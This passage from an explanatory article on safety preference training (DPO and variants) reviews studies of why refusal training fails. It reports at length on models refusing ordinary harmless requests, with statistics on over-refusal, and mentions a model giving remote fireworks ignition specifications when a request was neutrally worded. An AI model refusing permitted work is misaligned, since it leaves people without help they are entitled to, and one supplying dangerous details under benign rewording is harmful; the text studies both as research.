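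Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random, so PairRM's choices between refusals can't be the main cause. They could contribute if PairRM usually preferred the gentler refusal, because training would then push the model towards compliance, just as preferring No to Never pushes it towards Yes in the three-word example. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs with very similar answers as noisy, because the preference in them is weak or ambiguous. Random labels are the extreme case, because they reflect no preference between the two refusals.

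It is harder to explain why refusal fell about as much when Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal as it did with the full dataset. If probability simply moved to the opposite kind of answer, these pairs should have made refusals more likely. The theorem for longer answers doesn't determine where the probability goes, because the relevant coefficients can have either sign. The result is consistent with probability moving from one harmful answer to others, and also with training generally damaging the model's refusals, as arithmetic training did in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

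The high learning rate may have made the effect larger. Razin and colleagues chose the highest rate at which training stayed stable, 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate in Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues then compared three ways of preventing the drop:

| Training | Log probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Log probability of preferred answers, Llama | Effect on refusal |
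|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rise |
| DPO on all pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop, but less improvement than with filtering |
| DPO on distinct answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

As expected, the length-adjusted CHES score tended to be high for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals and low for mixed pairs. Filtering the data to keep only the lowest-scoring 5% to 15% of pairs prevented the drop in refusal. When larger shares were kept, refusal fell again.

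Five per cent of the training data is only about 18 pairs, enough for roughly one update instead of twelve. Less training alone would probably have reduced the damage, though it wouldn't explain why refusal rose. A random sample of 18 pairs would have been a useful comparison, but none of the four conditions included one.

The preferred refusals still became much less probable in the filtered run. This was displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, but it was harmless because the model refused more often. The log probability of the preferred answers is therefore a poor guide to the refusal rate.

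**Adding an SFT term.** This method rewards the model directly for making the preferred answer more probable:

new loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(y⁺ | x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the reward. In the phishing example, both outcomes have a DPO loss of 0.127. With λ at 0.1, the new loss is 1.927 if the refusal's log-probability rises to −18 and 2.327 if it falls to −22, so training now favours the first outcome. In the equation for the preferred answer's rate of change, the SFT term adds λ × ‖∇ log π(y⁺ | x)‖², which is never negative. If λ is too small, this addition may not outweigh the downward push. Razin and colleagues tried three values of λ for each model and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, which made the comparison with filtering fair to the SFT term.

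Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers may have helped less than filtering out pairs of similar answers because it raises the probability of one particular refusal without giving the model a clearer contrast to learn from. Most pairs still trained the model to make one refusal more probable than another. Some other losses limit displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, by giving that answer more weight in the margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

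Razin and colleagues also tested pairs of more distinct answers. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, they paired a random refusal with a random non-refusal from the benchmark's hand-labelled answers, which come from many models. Training on these pairs made the preferred answers more probable, and refusal didn't drop.

This change made every pair a mixed pair and also brought in answers from other models. The learning rate for this data was also five times lower. The result shows that the combination works, but not how much the other models' answers contributed. Li and colleagues found that training a model on refusals it didn't write can make it refuse too much. An evaluation that uses only unsafe prompts can't detect this.

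### Selecting pairs from larger datasets

More recent experiments with much larger datasets also favour mixed pairs. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5B Qwen2.5 chat model on PKU-SafeRLHF, one drawing from all 63,094 preference pairs and the other from the 5,406 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They gave the models adversarially worded harmful requests and had a language model judge how often the answers provided usable help. Before this training, the model provided usable help 34.9% of the time.

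| Number of pairs | Harmful compliance, all kinds of pair | Harmful compliance, mixed pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 for mixed pairs) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Mixed pairs did better at every size, so the gap can't be due to the amount of training. The 5,406 mixed pairs also did better than the full dataset, which is nearly twelve times as large. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same comparison gave 0.0% for mixed pairs and 12.5% for the full dataset. The results for 500 pairs or more come from single runs, but repeated runs at smaller sizes varied by only about one percentage point.

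These rates measure harmful compliance, so they don't show whether preferred answers lost probability. Displacement may be one reason the other pairs helped less. Another may be that many of them contrast two harmful answers, so the model learns little about refusing from them.

Stronger contrast can also increase over-refusal. Training on the mixed pairs raised the small Qwen model's over-refusal on XSTest from 47.6% to 69.2%, so part of its safety gain may come from refusing more requests in general. The Llama model's over-refusal fell from 10.8% before training to 8.8% after training on mixed pairs, or 9.2% after training on the full dataset.

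Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, select pairs by a related measure. They represent each pair by the average hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one. The length-adjusted CHES score is closely connected to this difference. Writing h⁺ and h⁻ for the two averages,

(h⁺ · h⁻) − (h⁺ · h⁺) = −h⁺ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

so a pair has a low score when the difference is large and points the same way as the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues look for large differences too, but they also want the differences to point in many directions. A pair adds little if the selection already contains others like it.

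From five safety datasets with 259,000 pairs in total, they selected 30,000. Their robustness score is one minus the average rate at which four sets of adversarial prompts get harmful answers:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.616 |
| 30,000 random pairs | 0.811 | 0.692 |
| 30,000 selected pairs | 0.966 | 0.773 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 0.977 | 0.744 |

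Selection recovered almost all the benefit of the full dataset on the Llama model and slightly exceeded it on the Gemma model. But when Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs only by the size of the difference between the two responses, the rate of harmful answers on one adversarial test rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. They attribute this to a selection full of easy, similar examples. Filtering by CHES score alone could cause the same problem, because the score rates each pair separately and doesn't account for repetition.

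### Where the effect is likely to appear

The sharp drop in refusal came from data in which most pairs consisted of two refusals. Datasets with more varied pairs usually improve safety. DPO made models safer when it used the full PKU-SafeRLHF data, Zhang and colleagues' random selections, or the pairs that Alami and colleagues used to train Falcon 11B. These datasets surely contain some pairs of similar answers, but the mixed pairs seem to have outweighed them.

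Developers are most likely to get many two-refusal pairs when they generate new pairs from a model that already refuses well. If a model refused every harmful prompt 95% of the time, independently for each answer, 90% of its pairs would be two refusals and fewer than 10% would be mixed. In practice, models refuse some prompts almost always and others rarely, which makes mixed pairs rarer still. A model that refuses 74.4% of the time would produce two refusals in 55% of its pairs if it were equally likely to refuse every prompt, but Razin and colleagues found over 70%.

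Generating more answers per prompt helps, because the model with the 95% refusal rate would produce at least one refusal and one non-refusal for about 19% of prompts if it gave four answers instead of two. The LLM-jp-4 recipe uses four answers but can still pair two refusals, as can Li and colleagues' recipe when the model's ordinary answer is a refusal. Discarding such pairs would remove the most obvious risk, but also some examples of how to decline well.

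Displacement can also occur in general helpfulness data, which contains few refusals, as the UltraFeedback experiment shows. Razin and colleagues think it is often harmless there, because an ordinary request has many good answers and DPO usually improves general performance. Pairs can also affect each other across prompts. In the version of their theory for many one-token examples, a preferred answer tends to lose probability if it is the dispreferred answer to another prompt. In chat data, stock refusals are often preferred for harmful requests and dispreferred for harmless ones.

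How the effect changes with model size is less clear. The two models in the refusal experiment had two and eight billion parameters, and the larger one's refusal rate fell more, by 41 percentage points against 26. They come from different developers and started with different refusal rates, so this doesn't establish a trend. Guan and colleagues applied DPO to a 14B Qwen2.5 model, and its harmful compliance on the same adversarial test fell from 21.7% to 4.8%, but they used only mixed pairs. The much larger Tülu 3 models also lost some safety during DPO, but their mix of general and safety data makes it hard to say whether displacement was responsible. Even if larger models tolerate similar pairs better, those that refuse more consistently will also produce more pairs of two refusals when developers train them on their own answers.

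## Teaching a model when not to refuse

If every preference pair ranks a safe answer above a harmful one, the training data contains no requests that sound dangerous but deserve help, so the model can lower its loss by refusing more requests of every kind. Some developers therefore add pairs in which the refusal is the worse answer. Recent studies have found conflicting results on whether DPO makes models refuse more or fewer harmless requests.

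### Readiness to refuse and telling requests apart

Suppose a chat model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones that resemble them. Three developers train it further, with these invented results:

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| C | 70% | 2% | 2.58 |

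The last column borrows a measure from signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that the model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score passes a cut-off. The scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

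where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For the original model, this gives 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81.

Version A separates harmful from harmless requests as well as the original does. Its developer has only lowered the cut-off for refusing, which makes the model more likely to refuse any request. Versions B and C separate the two kinds of request better. A and B refuse harmful requests at the same rate, and C refuses them at the same rate as the original, so a developer needs the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests to see what training did. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, so small differences in separation mean little.

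### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Contrast data consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, each with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal. For example, a user might ask how to hide a birthday present from a partner. The preferred answer suggests the boot of the car, and the rejected one declines to help with deception. In another pair in the same dataset, a user might ask how to hide a stolen passport from the police, and the refusal is preferred. Refusing all prompts more often lowers the loss on the passport pair but raises it on the present pair, so to lower both, the model has to respond to the words that differ.

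Röttger and colleagues built matched prompts like these for testing. CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset from Brahman and colleagues, was an early source of prompts for training. It contains requests that a model should not simply fulfil, some because they are dangerous and others merely because they are incomplete. Researchers still use it, mainly for the prompts that a model should refuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) combines 100 of its unsafe prompts with 100 harmless ones from real conversations to look for opening words that make a base model refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses 2,596 of its prompts with safety concerns and, for lack of matched harmless prompts, adds 430 harmless ones from WildGuard's data. A model can often separate unmatched prompts like these by topic alone, without learning which requests within a topic it should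 refuse.

Newer datasets match the prompts more closely. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a generator that writes two prompts about one topic, one asking for facts or history and the other for propaganda or incitement. The project trains by self-distillation, in which a model writes the answers itself and then imitates a selection of them. In an early version nobody checked the answers, so some of the "helpful" examples could have been refusals. A later version keeps only confirmed non-refusals. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) adds contrasting images to preference data for models that process images.

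Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag give the largest recent example for DPO in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). They started with 2,500 harmful English prompts and had a language model replace the harmful phrases with labelled slots, such as one for an illegal substance. They translated these templates into 43 other languages, then filled the slots with harmful or harmless terms, so that each harmful prompt differs from its harmless version only in those terms.

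Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals and helpful answers, followed by DPO on the model's own samples. A harmful prompt produced a preference pair only if the model had both refused and complied, which was rare after SFT. For a harmless prompt, a refusal was always available, because the model could be told to refuse in a system prompt if necessary. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, this gave 5,088 harmful pairs and 53,184 harmless ones. The DPO loss also included an SFT term with a weight of 0.2.

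These are the percentages of harmless prompts that four chat models refused before training, after SFT and after DPO. The matched prompts are harmless twins of prompts from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, averaged over about 60 languages:

| Model | Matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 |
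| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

DPO lowered over-refusal on the matched prompts in all four models. After DPO, the models still gave unsafe answers to fewer than 3% of the harmful prompts, although more than nine in ten Apertus pairs had favoured helping. The models had probably learned to refuse mainly during the earlier SFT stage.

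### Safe partial answers

Some requests have no answer that is both complete and safe. If someone asks how car thieves work, a developer may want the model to give a general overview but no instructions. DPO can train towards this with the overview as the preferred answer, but the effect depends on the rejected answer. If the rejected answer is a refusal, training makes the model more likely to answer, but it could also make a detailed guide more likely, because the guide shares much of its wording with the overview. If the rejected answer is the guide, training counters that risk but doesn't train the model to prefer the overview to a refusal. The developer therefore needs both kinds of pair.

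Neuwinger and colleagues call prompts of this kind "bounded". In their Apertus data, 830 pairs (1.4%) rank a safe partial answer above a refusal. They leave bounded prompts out of their over-refusal test, so the results don't show what effect these pairs had. A milder option is to keep the refusal but add an explanation and alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal activations, without further training.

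OpenAI's safe-completion training pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a case in which the o3 model gave full electrical specifications for setting off fireworks remotely when the request was neutrally worded, and refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. Its training had taught it to judge the user's intent, which the wording can hide. The newer method judges the answer instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe high-level answer, and a refusal that suggests something else. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer earns

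reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the overview of car theft scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a detailed guide 1 and 0. Their rewards are 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The overview beats both alternatives under one rule, where DPO would need two pairs. The same product could also rank sampled answers for a DPO dataset.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the method of safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method made answers safer when the intent was ambiguous and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, though some improvement was guaranteed because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers,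 who didn't use the scale, also found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old one's.

### False refusals in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, report one of the sharpest falls in over-refusal after DPO. They translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa and corrected 3,000 of them by hand. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B with SFT followed by DPO, once on the corrected examples and once on all 10,000. A Gemini model judged the models' answers to 500 harmful prompts and 200 ordinary harmless questions.

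| Training | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality on harmful prompts (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT and DPO, corrected examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, all examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, all examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches the model when to refuse. They argue that ranking a refusal above a compliant answer widens the gap between the two and so makes refusal more precise. But these pairs are attached to harmful prompts, so they only favour refusing. They include no harmless questions and do not penalise needless refusals. If their effect spread to harmless prompts, the model would most likely refuse more of them.

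The sample answers suggest a different explanation, that DPO undid the SFT stage and removed its fluent refusals along with its needless ones. The judge counted any safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, including nonsense. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, neither the untrained model nor the DPO model declined. The untrained model described the shop, and the DPO model made muddled claims about the brand's history. Both replied in Chinese when asked about a Hausa food made from millet. After DPO, the model's false refusals, helpfulness and language quality were all close to what they had been before any training.

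The cause is unclear. DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference, so the objective doesn't reward a return to the model's earlier behaviour. Displacement could have removed the new refusals, or the DPO run may have failed to keep the SFT weights. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that DPO alone made text worse but SFT followed by DPO gave fluent, safe answers, so a loss of fluency isn't inevitable.

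Preference data that ranks refusals higher may not teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO. In one, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. It had learned to score two given answers, but it still began its own answers by complying.

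### Five models in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used a much larger test, with 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. They also counted only actual refusals, so a confused answer to a harmful prompt didn't count as one. Their automatic judge matched human labels on 88.7% of 300 answers.

SFT on refusals alone quickly made the models refuse nearly everything. After ten updates, or 320 examples, ALLaM and Llama refused at least 99.9% of the harmless prompts, and Fanar refused 96%. The two Qwen models took about 30 updates to pass 80%. Adding helpful examples prevented this over-refusal. Of the mixtures tested, 95% helpful examples and 5% refusals worked best for four of the five models.

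Zbib and colleagues then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs on harmful prompts, each ranking a refusal above a harmful answer, and 10,000 on harmless prompts. In one version, the harmless pairs contrast two helpful answers. In the other, they rank a helpful answer above a refusal. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then of harmful ones:

| Model | Before | Mixed SFT | DPO, help over help | DPO, help over refusal |
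|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

DPO made Llama and Fanar more likely to refuse and the Qwen models less likely, but it does not seem to have clearly improved any model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by the separation formula. Mixed SFT raised the separation in every model, for example from 1.91 to 2.33 in Qwen 7B and from 1.23 to 2.36 in Fanar. Help-over-refusal DPO then left it almost unchanged in Qwen 7B (2.34) and Llama (2.23 before, 2.26 after), and lowered it by about 0.2 in ALLaM and Qwen 3B. The comparison is slightly unfair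 to DPO because Zbib and colleagues had picked the SFT versions as the best of many runs.

The two versions of DPO gave nearly the same rates, which is surprising if penalising needless refusals is what matters. One likely reason is that the harmless prompts came from general preference data, not from prompts that resemble harmful ones. Making a refusal less probable after an ordinary question may hardly affect how the model responds to a suspicious-sounding one. Individual runs can also go badly wrong. When Zbib and colleagues put the harmful pairs first in the training file, Llama refused 74.8% of harmless prompts instead of about 30%. They don't attribute this to the order, because the training software reshuffled the data.

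### Why the studies disagree

In September 2026, Guan and colleagues found that DPO on mixed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF raised over-refusal on XSTest from 20.5% to 27.7%, averaged over three models. The whole increase came from the 1.5B Qwen model, whose rate rose by 21.6 points. The rate for the 14B Qwen model rose from 3.2% to 5.2%, and the rate for the 8B Llama model fell by two points.

A high starting rate of needless refusals leaves more to remove, but it did not reliably lead to a fall. The 1.5B Qwen model started with the highest rate and still rose. In the Arabic study, Llama and Qwen 3B had almost identical rates after SFT, and DPO moved them in opposite directions. The measured effect of DPO also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The Hausa result is a fall of 29.5 points from the SFT model but a rise of 1.4 points from the untrained one. Neuwinger and colleagues'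 Llama model likewise fell from 14.1% to 5.3% during DPO, having started at 4.5% before SFT. In both cases DPO mainly removed over-refusal that SFT had just added, whereas Guan and colleagues applied DPO directly to finished chat models.

**Harmless prompts in the pairs.** The studies also differ in how often their data penalises a refusal:

| Study | Pairs that rank help above refusal | Over-refusal after DPO |
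|---|---|---|
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 91% (Apertus) | Lower in all four models on matched prompts |
| Zbib and colleagues, second version | 50% | Lower in both Qwen models, unchanged in ALLaM, higher in Llama |
| Guan and colleagues | None | Higher in both Qwen models, lower in Llama |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | None | Lower than after SFT, similar to the untrained model |

Setting aside the Hausa models, over-refusal falls most consistently where most pairs favour helping and the prompts closely resemble harmful ones. Lyu and Rahmani measured a fall in over-refusal that fits this pattern, since most of their pairs penalised needless refusals. Guan and colleagues' results also support it. When they fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 20,000 ordinary instructions after DPO, its over-refusal dropped from 69.2% to 32.4%, although it also lost some of its safety. The pattern is only suggestive,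 because these studies also differ in their models, languages and training settings. A direct test would train one model on equal numbers of lookalike and ordinary harmless prompts.

DPO can raise a model's refusal rate on one benchmark and lower it on another. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base version of Apertus, DPO raised its refusals on OR-Bench from 15.0% to 23.7%. On the harmless prompts of JailbreakBench, refusals fell from 14.3% to 5.0%, and on XSTest they stayed at 0.4%. This may be partly because some OR-Bench prompts aren't harmless. The study's judge model classified about 20% of them as harmful, and a model that became better at recognising harm would refuse more of those. This can't be the full explanation, because the Olmo chat model's refusal rate rose by 23.4 points during DPO, more than the harmful prompts could account for.

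The matched prompts have a similar weakness, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. They often disagreed because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. A careful person might therefore defend some of the refusals that these tests count as errors.

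## Changing the shape of the reward

A developer whose model refuses too little or too much can also keep the preference pairs unchanged and change the loss. Reward shaping changes the reward or the margin that the loss fits, for example by adding an offset or replacing the logarithm with another curve. This changes how far and how hard training pushes the two answers in a pair apart, whereas relabelling the data swaps which answer counts as better.

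"Reward shaping" has an older and narrower meaning in reinforcement learning. When a reward is too rare to learn from, researchers add smaller rewards designed to leave the best policy (the best way of choosing actions) unchanged. A robot in a maze might gain points for moving towards the exit and lose the same number for moving away, so that wandering back and forth earns nothing. In DPO, reward shaping usually changes which model has the lowest loss, and is intended to do so.

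### A fixed target for the margin

A wider margin always lowers the DPO loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can override the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If everyone prefers a refusal over a phishing email, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal model then gives the email zero probability, whatever the value of beta.

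Preferences are rarely unanimous, but a small sample can make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer the refusal and three people vote, all three choose it about half the time. Many datasets have only one vote per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human feedback is less affected because its separate reward model usually underfits, which keeps the rewards finite.

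Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that people prefer the model's answer, which can't exceed one. Suppose a dataset contains the refusal and the email equally often, and people always prefer the refusal. Against an answer drawn at random, the refusal wins 75% of the time and the email 25%, if an answer paired with itself counts as half a win. The difference is one half, and this becomes the target for the margin. In the scaling used by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss for one pair is

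IPO loss = (margin − ½)²

IPO replaces beta in the margin with its own constant, usually written τ. The gradient weight changes from σ(−margin) to 1 − 2 × margin, which is zero at the target and negative beyond it. In the phishing example, where the margin is 2.0, the weight is −3, so the next update would make the refusal less probable relative to the email. With τ at 0.1, IPO's target is to widen the gap between the two log probabilities by 5, but DPO had already widened it by 20.

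This limit should reduce over-refusal, because no pair can keep pushing the model towards refusing. It could also leave harmful behaviour in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a fixed distance from the reference model's ranking. If the reference model makes a harmful answer 3,000 times as likely as the refusal, a model that fits the target perfectly with τ at 0.1 still makes the harmful answer about 20 times as likely. A smaller τ moves the target further from the reference model's ranking.

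IPO doesn't rule out displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model.

### Larger offsets for clearer preferences

IPO has the same target for every pair, although some preferences are much stronger than others. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use scores for the two answers to set a different offset for each pair. Their method, ODPO, has the loss

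ODPO loss = −log σ(margin − Δ), where Δ = α × log(score of y⁺ − score of y⁻)

The constant α sets the strength of the offset, and at zero the method is ordinary DPO. The gradient weight is σ(Δ − margin). Suppose a judge gives the refusal 5 points for safety and the phishing email 1. With α at 1, the offset is log 4, or 1.39, and the weights compare as follows:

| Margin | DPO | IPO | ODPO, scores 4 points apart |
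|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | −3 | 0.35 |
| 4.0 | 0.02 | −7 | 0.07 |

At a margin of 2.0, ODPO still pushes the refusal and the email apart about three times as hard as DPO.

The logarithm is negative when the scores differ by less than one point. A pair of refusals that score 5 and 4.5 has an offset of −0.69 and a starting weight of 0.33, so ODPO gives near-ties less weight than DPO does. This might reduce the displacement that pairs of similar refusals cause. But the offsets favour refusal only if the scores measure safety. If they measure helpfulness, the largest offsets could go to pairs that rank a detailed harmful answer above a curt refusal.

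Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on toxicity. They gave GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, up to 10,000 prompts that tended to produce toxic text, generated two continuations for each and scored them with a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 training examples, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000, DPO came much closer to ODPO. Toxicity is related to refusal, but a continuation can be non-toxic without declining anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether ODPO would change a chat model's refusal rate.

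The gain may also have come from training less on near-ties rather than from requiring wider margins. If the classifier's scores lay between 0 and 1, every difference between two scores was below one, so no offset was positive.

Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO variants lists other ways to give clear preferences more influence, such as adjusting beta to the differences in reward within each batch of pairs.

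### Average probability per token

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) changes the reward itself. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but a chat model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that the two often disagree. Among the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, almost half had a preferred answer with the lower average log probability per token. SimPO uses that average as the reward and drops the reference model:

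SimPO reward = (β / number of tokens) × log π(y | x)

SimPO loss = −log σ(reward of y⁺ − reward of y⁻ − γ)

Here γ is a target margin, the same for every pair. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well, with beta between 2 and 2.5. The gradient weight is σ(γ − difference in reward), so even at the start of training it depends on how the model currently ranks the pair.

Dividing by length matters for refusals because they are often short. Suppose the refusal in the phishing example has 20 tokens and the email has 100. After DPO, their log probabilities are −18 and −43, or −0.9 and −0.43 per token. The refusal is far more probable than the email as a whole but less probable per token. With β at 2 and γ at 1, SimPO gives the pair a weight of 0.87, compared with DPO's 0.12, and keeps training on it.

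Each token of the refusal also gets five times the weight of each token of the email. This could counteract displacement when the refusal is the preferred answer, but when a long helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal, the same weighting lowers the refusal's probability more strongly. SimPO could therefore strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on the data.

A larger γ doesn't prevent displacement either. As Meng and colleagues raised it, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the preferred answers became less probable on average. Chat quality improved at first and then declined.

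Without a reference model, the loss has no term that keeps the model close to the refusals it learned in SFT. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models still stayed fairly close to the SFT model, which they attribute partly to small learning rates and varied data. But they measured this on preferred answers from held-out preference data, so it is weak evidence about answers to harmful requests.

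On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points across four model set-ups, while IPO scored 3.3 to 6.5 points below DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned every method thoroughly and found that many variants had no advantage over ordinary DPO.

### A power curve in place of the logarithm

SimPO's reward is still a logarithm. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, replace it with a family of curves. If p is the average probability per token (the geometric mean), the reward is

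AlphaPO reward = β × (1 − p^(−α)) / α

As α approaches zero, the reward becomes SimPO's β × log p. When α is −1, the reward is a straight line, β × (p − 1). When α is 1, it is β × (1 − 1/p), which falls steeply for improbable answers. The loss is otherwise the same as SimPO's.

Compared with SimPO, the push on each answer's average log probability is multiplied by p^(−α). With a positive α, the answer that is less probable per token therefore gets the larger share. While the model still ranks the pair wrongly, this is the preferred answer, and training mostly pulls it up. Once the ranking is right, it is the dispreferred answer, and pushing that down can drag similar preferred answers with it. But the weight on the whole pair also shrinks much faster. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with two one-token answers whose log probabilities are −1 and −2:

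| α | Gradient size, pair ranked wrongly | Gradient size, pair ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 3.41 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 7.05 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 46.77 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 383.34 | 0.00000002 |

At α = 1, training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and has little effect on the rest. With safety data, this could correct the model where it favours a harmful answer without making refusals it already strongly favours even more likely. Over-refusal might then rise less, but very large updates on the misranked pairs could destabilise training.

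Gupta and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2 when training Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Displacement was greatest when α was near zero and smaller at both extremes, so α does control displacement, but raising it doesn't always push displacement in the same direction. Chat scores were highest at slightly positive values of α, not where displacement was smallest. With tuned settings, a Llama 3 8B model scored 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 42.1% for SimPO and 39.2% for DPO.

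These results, like most of the evidence for reward shaping, concern general helpfulness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial decision problems, and Amini and colleagues ran tests on film reviews and summaries as well as toxicity. The main tests of SimPO and AlphaPO are chat benchmarks.

### A comparison that measures safety

*Suan* tests reward shaping directly on safety and over-refusal. Its method, also called Suan, adds two terms:

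Preference term = −log σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + τ)

Regularisation term = the sum, over both answers, of log cosh(½ × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

Suan loss = preference term + β × regularisation term

The preference term doesn't use a reference model, so its effect shrinks once the preferred answer is clearly more probable than the rejected one. The constant τ, which is unrelated to the τ in IPO, makes the effect shrink sooner, whereas the offsets in SimPO and the positive offsets in ODPO make it last longer. In the phishing example, the refusal's log probability was already 5 higher than the email's before training. With τ at 1, Suan would give this pair a starting weight of 0.002, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and would hardly train on it.

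The function cosh is lowest at zero and rises on both sides, so the regularisation term penalises any increase or decrease in an answer's probability. Its pull on each answer levels off at half of beta. Because the term acts on the two answers separately, it resists displacement, but it also pulls a harmful answer's probability back up towards its old value.

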